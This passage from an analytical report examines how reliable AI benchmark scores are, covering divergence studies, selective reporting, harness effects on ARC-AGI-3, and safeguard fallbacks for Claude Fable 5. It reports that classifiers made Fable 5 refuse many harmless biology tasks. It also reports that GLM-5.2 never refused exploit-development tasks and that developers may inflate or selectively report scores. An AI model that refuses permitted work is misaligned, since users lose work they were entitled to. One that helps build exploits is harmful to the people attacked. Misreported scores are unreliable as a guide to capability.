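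An independent score can also be wrong. Epoch gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on a test where random guessing would earn 25%. If its developer had published a higher score, that score would have been a better guide to what the model knew.

Matching scores are also easier to get on GPQA Diamond than on most benchmarks, because each question has one correct letter and the model needs no tools. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, it first reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result to rule out configuration errors in its own setup. Agreement on such a test is weak evidence about claims that a model can repair software or work for hours with a browser. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that choices at every stage of testing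 those abilities can change the result.

### Two divergence rates from one database

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results from leaderboards, papers and test logs into a much larger collection. By June 4, 2026, it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Less reassuringly, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark.

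Many of the single reports come from outsiders, so 98.2% is not the share of developers' claims that lack confirmation. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 383 of the 401 models had only third-party results, six had only the developer's, and 12 had both. Developer-only reporting was most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%), in which a model uses tools to complete a task in several steps, and for general benchmarks (12.5%). It was rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

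Some of the apparent gaps may be due to missing entries in the database, which Reuel and colleagues acknowledge is incomplete. They list FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a benchmark on which only OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5. But Epoch AI itself runs FrontierMath on leading models, so the database may well be missing an outside score.

The remaining 1.8% of pairs, about 900, had scores from several parties. Reuel and colleagues give two rates of divergence for them, and the rates differ by a factor of seven:

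- In 7.2% of the pairs reported by several parties, or about 65 pairs, at least one metric diverged.
- In 94 of 181 metric groups, or 51.9%, the scores diverged. A metric group consists of scores from two or more organizations for the same model, on the same benchmark, by the same metric.

Both rates describe the same disagreements. One pair can contain several metrics, so about 65 divergent pairs could easily contain 94 divergent groups. The rates differ because their denominators differ. Most of the 900 pairs apparently had no two scores that the database could match on a single metric, and the lower rate counts those pairs as if the parties had agreed. The higher rate better measures how often scores are far apart when they can be compared.

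Neither rate measures how often *developers'* scores differ from independent ones, because a group can consist of scores from two outside organizations alone. *Evaluation Cards* gives its most striking example from two such organizations, which scored "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro. The company Hugging Face reported 20.9%, and the testing organization Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. Reuel and colleagues warn that ambiguous benchmark names could cause similar mismatches, which would inflate the divergence rate.

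The rule for calling scores divergent is simple. For each group, Reuel and colleagues compute

(highest score − lowest score)/(maximum possible − minimum possible)

and flag the group if the result is above 0.05. On a percentage scale this means a spread of more than 5 points. The rule ignores sampling error, which matters a great deal on short tests. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and two testers each ask it the same 100 questions once. If every answer is independent, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this happens less than 2% of the time. The spread between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of organizations reporting, even if all of them test correctly.

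The rule also does not depend on the direction of the difference, so it flags developers who understate a score as well as those who overstate one. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three sources. The lowest came from LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' self-reported results, and the highest from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, so the developer does not appear to have inflated its score.

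By this rule, all seven developers' scores in Epoch AI's comparison agreed with the independent tester's, since the largest gap was 2.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10-point gap would count as a divergence. The two studies are compatible because one compared large companies' best models on a benchmark that is easy to repeat, while the other covered any available results, including some that may have been mismatched.

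The records in *Evaluation Cards* rarely contain enough detail to explain a particular gap between scores. Reuel and colleagues checked for two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output, and for three more on agentic tests. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the records. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records included an average of 0.0% of the two basic settings, and the outsiders' records 16.6%. The developers' figure probably understates what they disclosed somewhat, because a setting mentioned in a footnote counts as missing until someone enters it in the database. Still, a reader who relied on these records would have to guess at the settings to rerun any of the 180 developer scores.

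### Disagreements that do not involve the developer

To judge whether developers inflate scores, we need to know how much scores differ when no evaluator is selling a product. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tested this using the shared database that supplies most of the results in *Evaluation Cards*, which they describe in *Every Eval Ever*. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM suite and compared each answer's score with the official record.

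Some mismatches had nothing to do with the models' abilities. On a test of matching product listings, the two runs used entirely different examples, although both followed the same published recipe. Batzner and colleagues traced this to a change in how the data-processing software ordered rows. On a reasoning test, the official record for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers that had all scored zero, while the local run produced real answers with low but nonzero scores. A reader who saw only the two averages might have wrongly concluded that the model's performance was unstable.

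On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the mismatches to randomness in the models' output. The average scores could differ by anything from zero, if the mismatches cancel out, to about 8 points, if they all go the same way. The records don't show what caused the other small disagreements.

Larger gaps also exist between independent testers. Batzner and colleagues cite scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, a difference that came from the evaluation harness. A gap between a developer's score and an independent one should therefore be compared with the gaps between independent scores, because a developer's score that is 5 points above one independent score may match another.

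This matters most for claims that one model beats another, since those require two scores. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight of the developers reran the competing models under one setup. In 22 reports, some or all of the competitors' scores came from other documents, which may have used different prompts or scoring. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

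In this study, two language models from different companies read and coded every report, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that each supporting quotation existed. No human has checked the results. The first two models agreed well on whether a report reran or copied scores and on third-party evaluation (0.73 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts are probably about right for the sample, but the sample goes back to 2020 and leaves out models whose documentation did not link to a paper. Türkoğlu notes that the excluded models are the least documented, so average practice may be worse than in the sample.

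Developers sometimes have to copy a competitor's published score because the competing model isn't available to test. The comparison can then be misleading even if both scores are accurate. A 3-point lead may come entirely from the new model's more favorable test setup, and reproducing only the new model's score would not reveal this.

### A reported bias of five points

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a research fellowship project at the AI safety training program SPAR, compared developers' self-reported scores with independent ones across many benchmarks, using data from LLM Stats, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. Over 194 pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR's results page gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

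If correct, this would be a large bias. The interval lies entirely above the one for the seven models in Epoch AI's comparison, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The 194 pairs cover 15 benchmarks rather than one, and developers may overstate scores more on benchmarks that allow more freedom in the setup. But the matching could also have created much of the gap. A new model often comes in several versions and reasoning levels, and developers usually advertise the strongest score. If that score was matched with an outsider's test of a weaker setting, it would look inflated even if both figures were right.

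SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's methodology page, reports that language models did most of the matching and that the project's own audit found 27 methodological problems. The serious ones include a bias toward reasoning models in choosing versions, rough conversions between scoring scales, and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers. The page also describes a gap of 0.2 points as "typical" of the average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0. It is plausible that published scores are higher on average, since developers are tempted to publish the best of several runs, but the 5-point figure is too uncertain to use as a correction.

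### Results that developers leave out

All these comparisons start from a score that the developer published, so they miss scores that the developer measured but didn't publish and benchmarks that it avoided because it expected to do badly. According to *GardenBench* (2026), developers conventionally test a new model on specialized benchmarks and use the results to demonstrate its strengths, while weaker results can stay undisclosed.

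A developer can make its model look substantially better than an equally good one by choosing which accurate scores to publish. For example, two models that are equally good overall might be tested on ten benchmarks, where the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 3.7 points on average. An outsider who repeated those five tests would find the same lead.

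CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest real case of published scores that matched independent ones well but gave a misleading overall picture. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on its own set of nine benchmarks. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well.

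On GPQA Diamond, the result that CAISI had reproduced, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. It also did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. The weaknesses appeared on tests missing from DeepSeek's report:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench, translating programs into another language | 44% | 60% |
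| CTF-Archive-Diamond, security challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a model from educational testing, in which the chance that system *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the system's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. Fitting this to the results put Opus 4.6 about 200 points above DeepSeek's model on CAISI's scale, which means that its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high. The size of the lag depends on the weights. CAISI counted five fields equally, so mathematics, where DeepSeek was strong, made up a fifth of the total. A suite with more mathematics would have shown a smaller lag.

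The result does not prove that DeepSeek hid anything. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so DeepSeek could not have reported it. The company may also have trained heavily on material resembling the public benchmarks, or those benchmarks may have leaked into its training data. CAISI could be biased, since it is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, but its advance commitment rules out one obvious form of bias. It also reported that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. In any of these cases, a customer who relied on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected would have overestimated the model.

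In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced the Chinese company's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest. It also agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and on PortBench it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

A missing score is poor evidence that a model would score badly. Z.ai had published no results on cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions, or safeguards against misuse, and CAISI found both good and bad results in those areas. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against the model, but the model never refused on ten tasks in developing software exploits.

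The public often cannot tell from a model's documentation why a score is missing. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published GPQA Diamond score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that their developers may never have run the test or may have run it and kept the result private. These explanations have very different implications.

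One statistical attempt to detect selection across the industry found no significant sign of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates benchmarks for which at least one leading laboratory had published a score from those for which none had. It estimates each model's capability twice, using 9 benchmarks from the first group and then 10 from the second. If laboratories were training for the published benchmarks, or reporting scores strategically, their models should look stronger on the first group.

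This is useful evidence against a large effect common to all laboratories, but the test would miss the most common kind of selection, in which each laboratory leaves out its own bad results. A benchmark counts as published once any laboratory reports it, even for a laboratory that omitted it. If every laboratory omitted its worst result but a competitor published a score on the same benchmark, the omitted benchmarks would all be in the "published" set and the comparison would show nothing unusual. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could also miss a moderate effect.

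Developers sometimes leave out whole subjects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them independent, for evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' coverage was sparse, and declining for bias and environmental impact, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helped adoption or a rule required it. Low priority, rather than a wish to hide bad results, probably accounts for many omissions. Outsiders can't fill all the gaps, because only developers know facts such as where their training data came from.

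### A sample that would give a true rate

An unbiased estimate of how often published scores differ from independent ones requires a random sample of published claims. Researchers would list every benchmark score in the model cards and launch posts of a chosen group of developers over, say, a year, then draw claims at random from that list before looking for independent results. Existing studies start with models that outsiders have already tested, so they overrepresent famous models and benchmarks that are cheap to run.

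If about 20% of claims diverge, estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8/0.05², or about 246 claims. The sample should include extra agentic tests because they offer more room for disagreement, but the results then need to be weighted by each kind's share of published claims. Suppose agentic scores make up 30% of published claims and diverge 40% of the time, while the rest diverge 10% of the time. The true overall rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%, or 19%. An unweighted sample with equal numbers of each kind would give 25%.

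For each claim, testers would run the benchmark under the developer's stated conditions and again under a common setup, since a score may hold only under the developer's conditions. They would repeat the runs and publish the difference between the developer's score and their own, including its direction and uncertainty, so that readers could tell overstatement from noise. Where developers released their answers to individual questions, testers could compare those answers directly with their own. A second independent group would repeat part of the sample to show how much independent scores differ from each other. The researchers should use that difference to decide how large a gap counts as a divergence, and they should decide this before they see how far the developers' scores are from the independent ones.

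Measuring selective reporting would require a second sample, of benchmarks. Researchers would fix a list of them before the models came out, as CAISI did, and run every model on the whole list. They could then check whether each model led its rivals by more on the benchmarks for which its developer had published scores than on the others. To learn whether a developer had deliberately withheld a result, they would also need its internal test records.

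Testers will be unable to recheck some claims because the model is no longer available, the test is private or the developer did not describe the setup. Leaving these claims out would favor developers who disclose little. Suppose that testers can recheck 210 of 250 randomly chosen claims and 42 of those diverge. The divergence rate is 20% among the rechecked claims, but for all 250 it could be anywhere from 17% (if every untested claim is sound) to 33% (if none is).

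## Whether a score belongs to the model or to the test conditions

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark without error and report scores 37 points apart. Both scores are accurate if anyone repeating either run under its original conditions would get roughly the same score. Such gaps can come from differences in the harness, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model, the model version, or the safeguards around it.

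### Five conditions behind a score

The harness matters most when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15. By comparison, Claude Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 differed by only 6.9 points when Anthropic ran them on the same benchmark in June 2026.

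Some of this effect has little to do with intelligence. Anthropic replaced its old harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because at one effort setting the old harness ran out of time 2.7 times as often as the new one. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the new harness and got 83%, while the benchmark's maintainers got 81% with the same harness and effort setting. Scores can evidently differ by 2 points even when two careful teams try to match their conditions.

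Prompts and sampling settings matter less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied them for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, the model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. On so short a test, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Its effect on a score depends on how much room for improvement the test leaves. Mythos 5 scored 98.3% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at low effort and 99.8% at every higher setting Anthropic tried. On a harder test, effort can move a score by tens of points. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra give the "maximum at any effort", so figures in the same column may come from different settings, and a customer may find no single setting that produces them all.

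The company that serves a model affects its score mainly when the model is open-weight, since anyone with enough hardware can sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same, and counted any error that persisted after three retries as a wrong answer. Every model's score varied between providers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short even though Epoch had requested a higher length limit. An intermediary did not pass the effort setting on to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels. Providers did noticeably worse with a recent model than with established ones, which is a problem because most people look up a model's scores in the weeks after its release.

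Even with a single provider, the choice of programming interface can change a model's score. The developer MiniMax reported, according to Epoch AI, that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, through the company's own interface than through the standard one most testers use.

The tested model may also differ from the one customers can use. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its tables is the version in its programming interface and coding tools, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The best-known dispute over versions concerns Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that Meta denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,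 later said the company had "fudged" the results. Yet Llama 4 Maverick's published score on GPQA Diamond was within 3 points of the one Epoch AI measured, so an outsider who checked only that benchmark would have noticed nothing wrong.

Safeguards rarely made much difference to general benchmarks until 2026. Claude Fable 5 changed that.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model launched, reports results on the semi-private games for two harnesses at six effort levels.

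| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

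The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On each turn, the model receives the state of the game, reasons privately and chooses an action. The standard harness discards that reasoning before the next turn, leaving the model only the notes it chose to carry forward. If it worked out that a certain tile opens a door but didn't write this down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter returns the private reasoning to the model with each new request, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

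The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so part of the 37-point gap between them may not be due to the harness. When both harnesses are run at the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points, depending on the level. Changing the effort level moved Astra's score by 45 points with the standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, where its scores were all close to the maximum. The effects of reasoning effort and harness on ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore depend on each other, and neither can be given as a single number.

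With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, for reasons that remain unexplained. Chance may have contributed, since ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once. If the "none" setting really turns private reasoning off, the 61.5-point gain in the bottom row would have to come from compaction or a fuller record of earlier turns, not from preserving that reasoning. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI has published a separate score for each feature.

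All 12 runs also cost more than ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, so readers can't rely on the limit to know how much computing went into the scores. The extra spending doesn't cast doubt on the scores.

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers read its attempts and found that it was starting afresh after every action. The harness was also dropping the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

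OpenAI argues that it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The standard harness, it says, therefore tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for and few customers would create. OpenAI adds that any developer can turn on the same two settings, and that it had seen generic harnesses produce surprisingly low scores before.

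ARC Prize argues that comparing models requires a common harness. The standard harness supplies everything a model needs to solve each game and treats every company's model the same way. The foundation also thinks restricting models to this harness tests something worthwhile, because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

OpenAI is right about what customers can expect, and the adapter's lower cost at every effort level supports its argument. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. A common harness is also less neutral than it looks, because it does the most harm to the models that rely most on the feature it lacks.

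But if every developer chose its own harness, nobody could tell how much of a lead came from the model. Epoch AI warns that customizing a harness for each model risks fitting it to the test. A blog post from Noqta, a technology company, describes an extreme case from ARC Prize's own testing, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness built for particular public games. OpenAI's two settings differ because they are general features that it did not design for ARC-AGI-3. A harness can also fall between these extremes. ARC Prize tested Astra in an outside group's harness that let it write and run programs, and the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the human players had no such tools.

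Keeping the two scores separate, as ARC Prize now does, seems the right solution. The problem came when readers compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in one row. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran on OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but not that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, or that the other two models' scores came from that standard harness. OpenAI knew that Sol did much better with retained reasoning, because it had published that score, 38.3%, itself.

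The comparison spread quickly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had repeated it without the caveat, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair version. The headline goes too far, because the harness alone did not produce 99.9%. Astra beat Sol by 55 points on the same standard harness, and Sol with retained reasoning was still far below Astra. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. If so, a comparison that gave every model its best available harness might show little difference between Astra and Opus 5, while the standard harness separates them by more than 30 points.

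Anthropic's June table also compares models across harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but more fairly. It labels GPT-5.5's 83.4% as a Codex result, which is higher than both scores GPT-5.5 got with the harness Anthropic used for its own models.

### A launch post that kept changing

Forlini, a reporter at *Fortune*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that several scores had changed within hours. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, withdrawn it, and then put it back online. It would not disclose its reasons for withdrawing the post, but said they had nothing to do with the scores. The last column below comes from a later version of the post.

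| Score | First copy, September 3 | Evening of September 3 | September 4 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

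OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model snapshot, harness and run. It said it had made "fixes" so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which would make last-minute changes more likely.

Noise could account for some of the changes. The FrontierMath percentages closely match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, which would make each problem worth about 2.4 percentage points. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% would then be a difference of four problems, and two properly conducted runs could easily differ by that much. The exploit score changed for a different reason. OpenAI said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, so 5.5% is the right figure for the product.

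The hallucination rate is harder to judge. It appears to measure how often a model makes false claims about its own abilities, and OpenAI's statement that Astra does this three times less often than Sol fits 12.2% and 4.2%. With the evening's figures, the ratio would have been almost five. Whether chance could halve Astra's rate depends on the number of test items. If each figure came from a separate run on *n* items, the standard error of the difference would be

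√[(0.042 × 0.958 + 0.02 × 0.98)/*n*].

With 100 items the standard error is 2.4 points, so a 2.2-point change could be noise. With 2,000 items it is 0.55 points, and the change would be four times the standard error. Anka Reuel, first author on *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, both Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of items and has "barely any details about the evaluation". Noise is also an odd explanation for two rates that fell together and then both returned to exactly their original values. That pattern looks more like a switch to a different version of the test or its scoring, and then back.

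Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to maximize a score. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and it helps with marketing. A change in Astra's reported ARC-AGI-3 score fits this description. The draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%, and the live post gave it as at least 99.9%. In ARC Prize's table, those are the adapter's scores at max effort and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one run with a better one.

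The edits are weak evidence of manipulation, because OpenAI reversed the most flattering ones and other edits raised the scores of two Claude models on a medical benchmark by about 2 points each. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that snapshots, settings and graders often change in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies state what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score. A one-line note beside each edit would have settled most of the argument. On the evening of September 3, the post showed a hallucination rate half as high as the one it showed the next day, with no explanation for the difference.

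### Claude Fable 5 and the model that answered for it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. Fable 5 did not answer requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Through the programming interface that most testers use, flagged requests got a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. The same question to Fable 5 could therefore get an answer in the apps and a refusal through the programming interface.

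Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this change moved the model from second place to 94th.

Neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy, but together they put limits on it. Let *r* be the share of questions that Fable 5 refused, *a* its accuracy on the rest, and *b* the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the refused ones. If both scores come from the same answers, then

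(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb* = 0.9318

(1 − *r*)*a* = 0.5556

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *rb* = 0.3762. Since *b* cannot exceed 1, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and since *a* cannot exceed 1, it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. So the score of 55.56% is almost entirely a measurement of the safeguards.

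How often the safeguards triggered depended on the subject. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before release, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic found fallbacks in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These figures are compatible because most customers rarely ask about subjects like graduate-level biology. This variation also means that an overall score can hide the problem. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index by only about 0.2 points.

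Terminal-Bench also shows that a fallback can cost more than the difference between the two models. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. If Opus had done as well as usual in the 20.9% of trials it took over, Fable 5 should have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%.

It scored 84.3%. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus may have struggled to continue work that another model had started. The 2.6-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

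Anthropic's system card for the two models handled this unevenly. It explained the fallback and had separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in its summary table, but most rows had a score for only one of them. Both had scores under the same conditions on just four benchmarks, three in coding and one in computer use. For GPQA Diamond, where Vals AI found a large effect, the card gave only the Mythos score. On ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding software from its compiled form, Anthropic said it gave no Fable score because the safeguards block the task.

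The right figure for a card depends on the claim it supports. An assessment of dangerous capabilities needs to test the model without safeguards, because an attacker might get around them. A person choosing an app needs the score with fallback, since it reflects the answers they will receive, whichever model writes them. A company building its own software on the API needs the score with refusals counted as failures, unless it turns the fallback on. For a card about a released product, the best headline figure is the score of the system as customers normally get it, labeled accurately, for example as "Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 fallback". The share of tasks that fell back should appear beside it. Without that share, readers could take 93.18% as evidence that Fable 5 answers science questions well, when it refused about two in five of them.

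A model's score on only the tasks it handled alone comes closest to measuring its own ability, but those tasks may be easier than the full set. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, accounts for this by comparing other models on the same tasks that Fable 5 handled alone. Fable 5 solved 22.8% of them, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%.

Reporting improved with the next release. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software blogger paddo (2026) notes that Anthropic's September launch table for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes both configurations, with a footnote on the 5.1 points that Fable lost on Terminal-Bench. paddo calls this a first, although the June system card already had both columns. paddo also describes what happens without such figures. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, users insisted that it had become less capable, but an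 outside tester found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) goes further by giving scores both ways and the number of tasks on which a fallback helped, so a reader can also calculate how the model did by itself.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Score on the remaining tasks |
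|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the three scores differ by a factor of four. More than half of the successes involved an older model, yet Fable 5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks it completed alone. Even together, these figures leave out some of what users lose. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many harmless biology tasks. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, the refusals usually came partway through a task, and in the median case the model had already run four commands. A user without a fallback loses that work as well as the answer.

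In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes the test conditions in the model's name, "Max, Default Fallback". This is easy to do and sensible, since the label stays with the score when someone copies it into another table.

### The numbers that would make claims comparable

Six numbers for each benchmark, reported with the exact model version and date, would have prevented most of the confusion over Astra and Fable 5. A card does not need to list every combination of harness, effort and safeguard. Here is how much of this information ARC Prize published for Astra and Anthropic published for Fable 5.

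| Number | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a harness available to all models | 62.7% at max effort | 84.3% at high effort |
| Score with the developer's own harness at the same effort | 98.6% | Not given |
| Share of tasks refused or passed to another model | Not given | 20.9% |
| Score with those tasks counted as failures | Not given | Not given |
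| Number of runs | One | Five |
| Cost of the run | $26,098 (standard), $17,332 (adapter) | Not given |

The first two numbers cover the questions that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about, and they have to come from the same effort level so that any difference between them is due to the harness. The third and fourth separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. If a model never refuses, the third is zero and the fourth adds no information, so most developers would have little extra work. Readers can use the number of runs and the spread between them to judge whether a later 2-point edit to the score matters. They can use the cost to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a bigger budget.

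Within each row of a comparison table, developers would also have to give every model the same harness or give every model its best one, and say which in the row's label. If a rival's score exists only under other conditions, the developer can print it with a label, as Anthropic did for GPT-5.5, or leave the cell empty. OpenAI could have followed this rule at Astra's launch without running any new tests, by printing 62.7% beside 7.8% and 30.2% and putting 99.9% in a separate row.

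## Whether written conclusions about risks and limitations hold up

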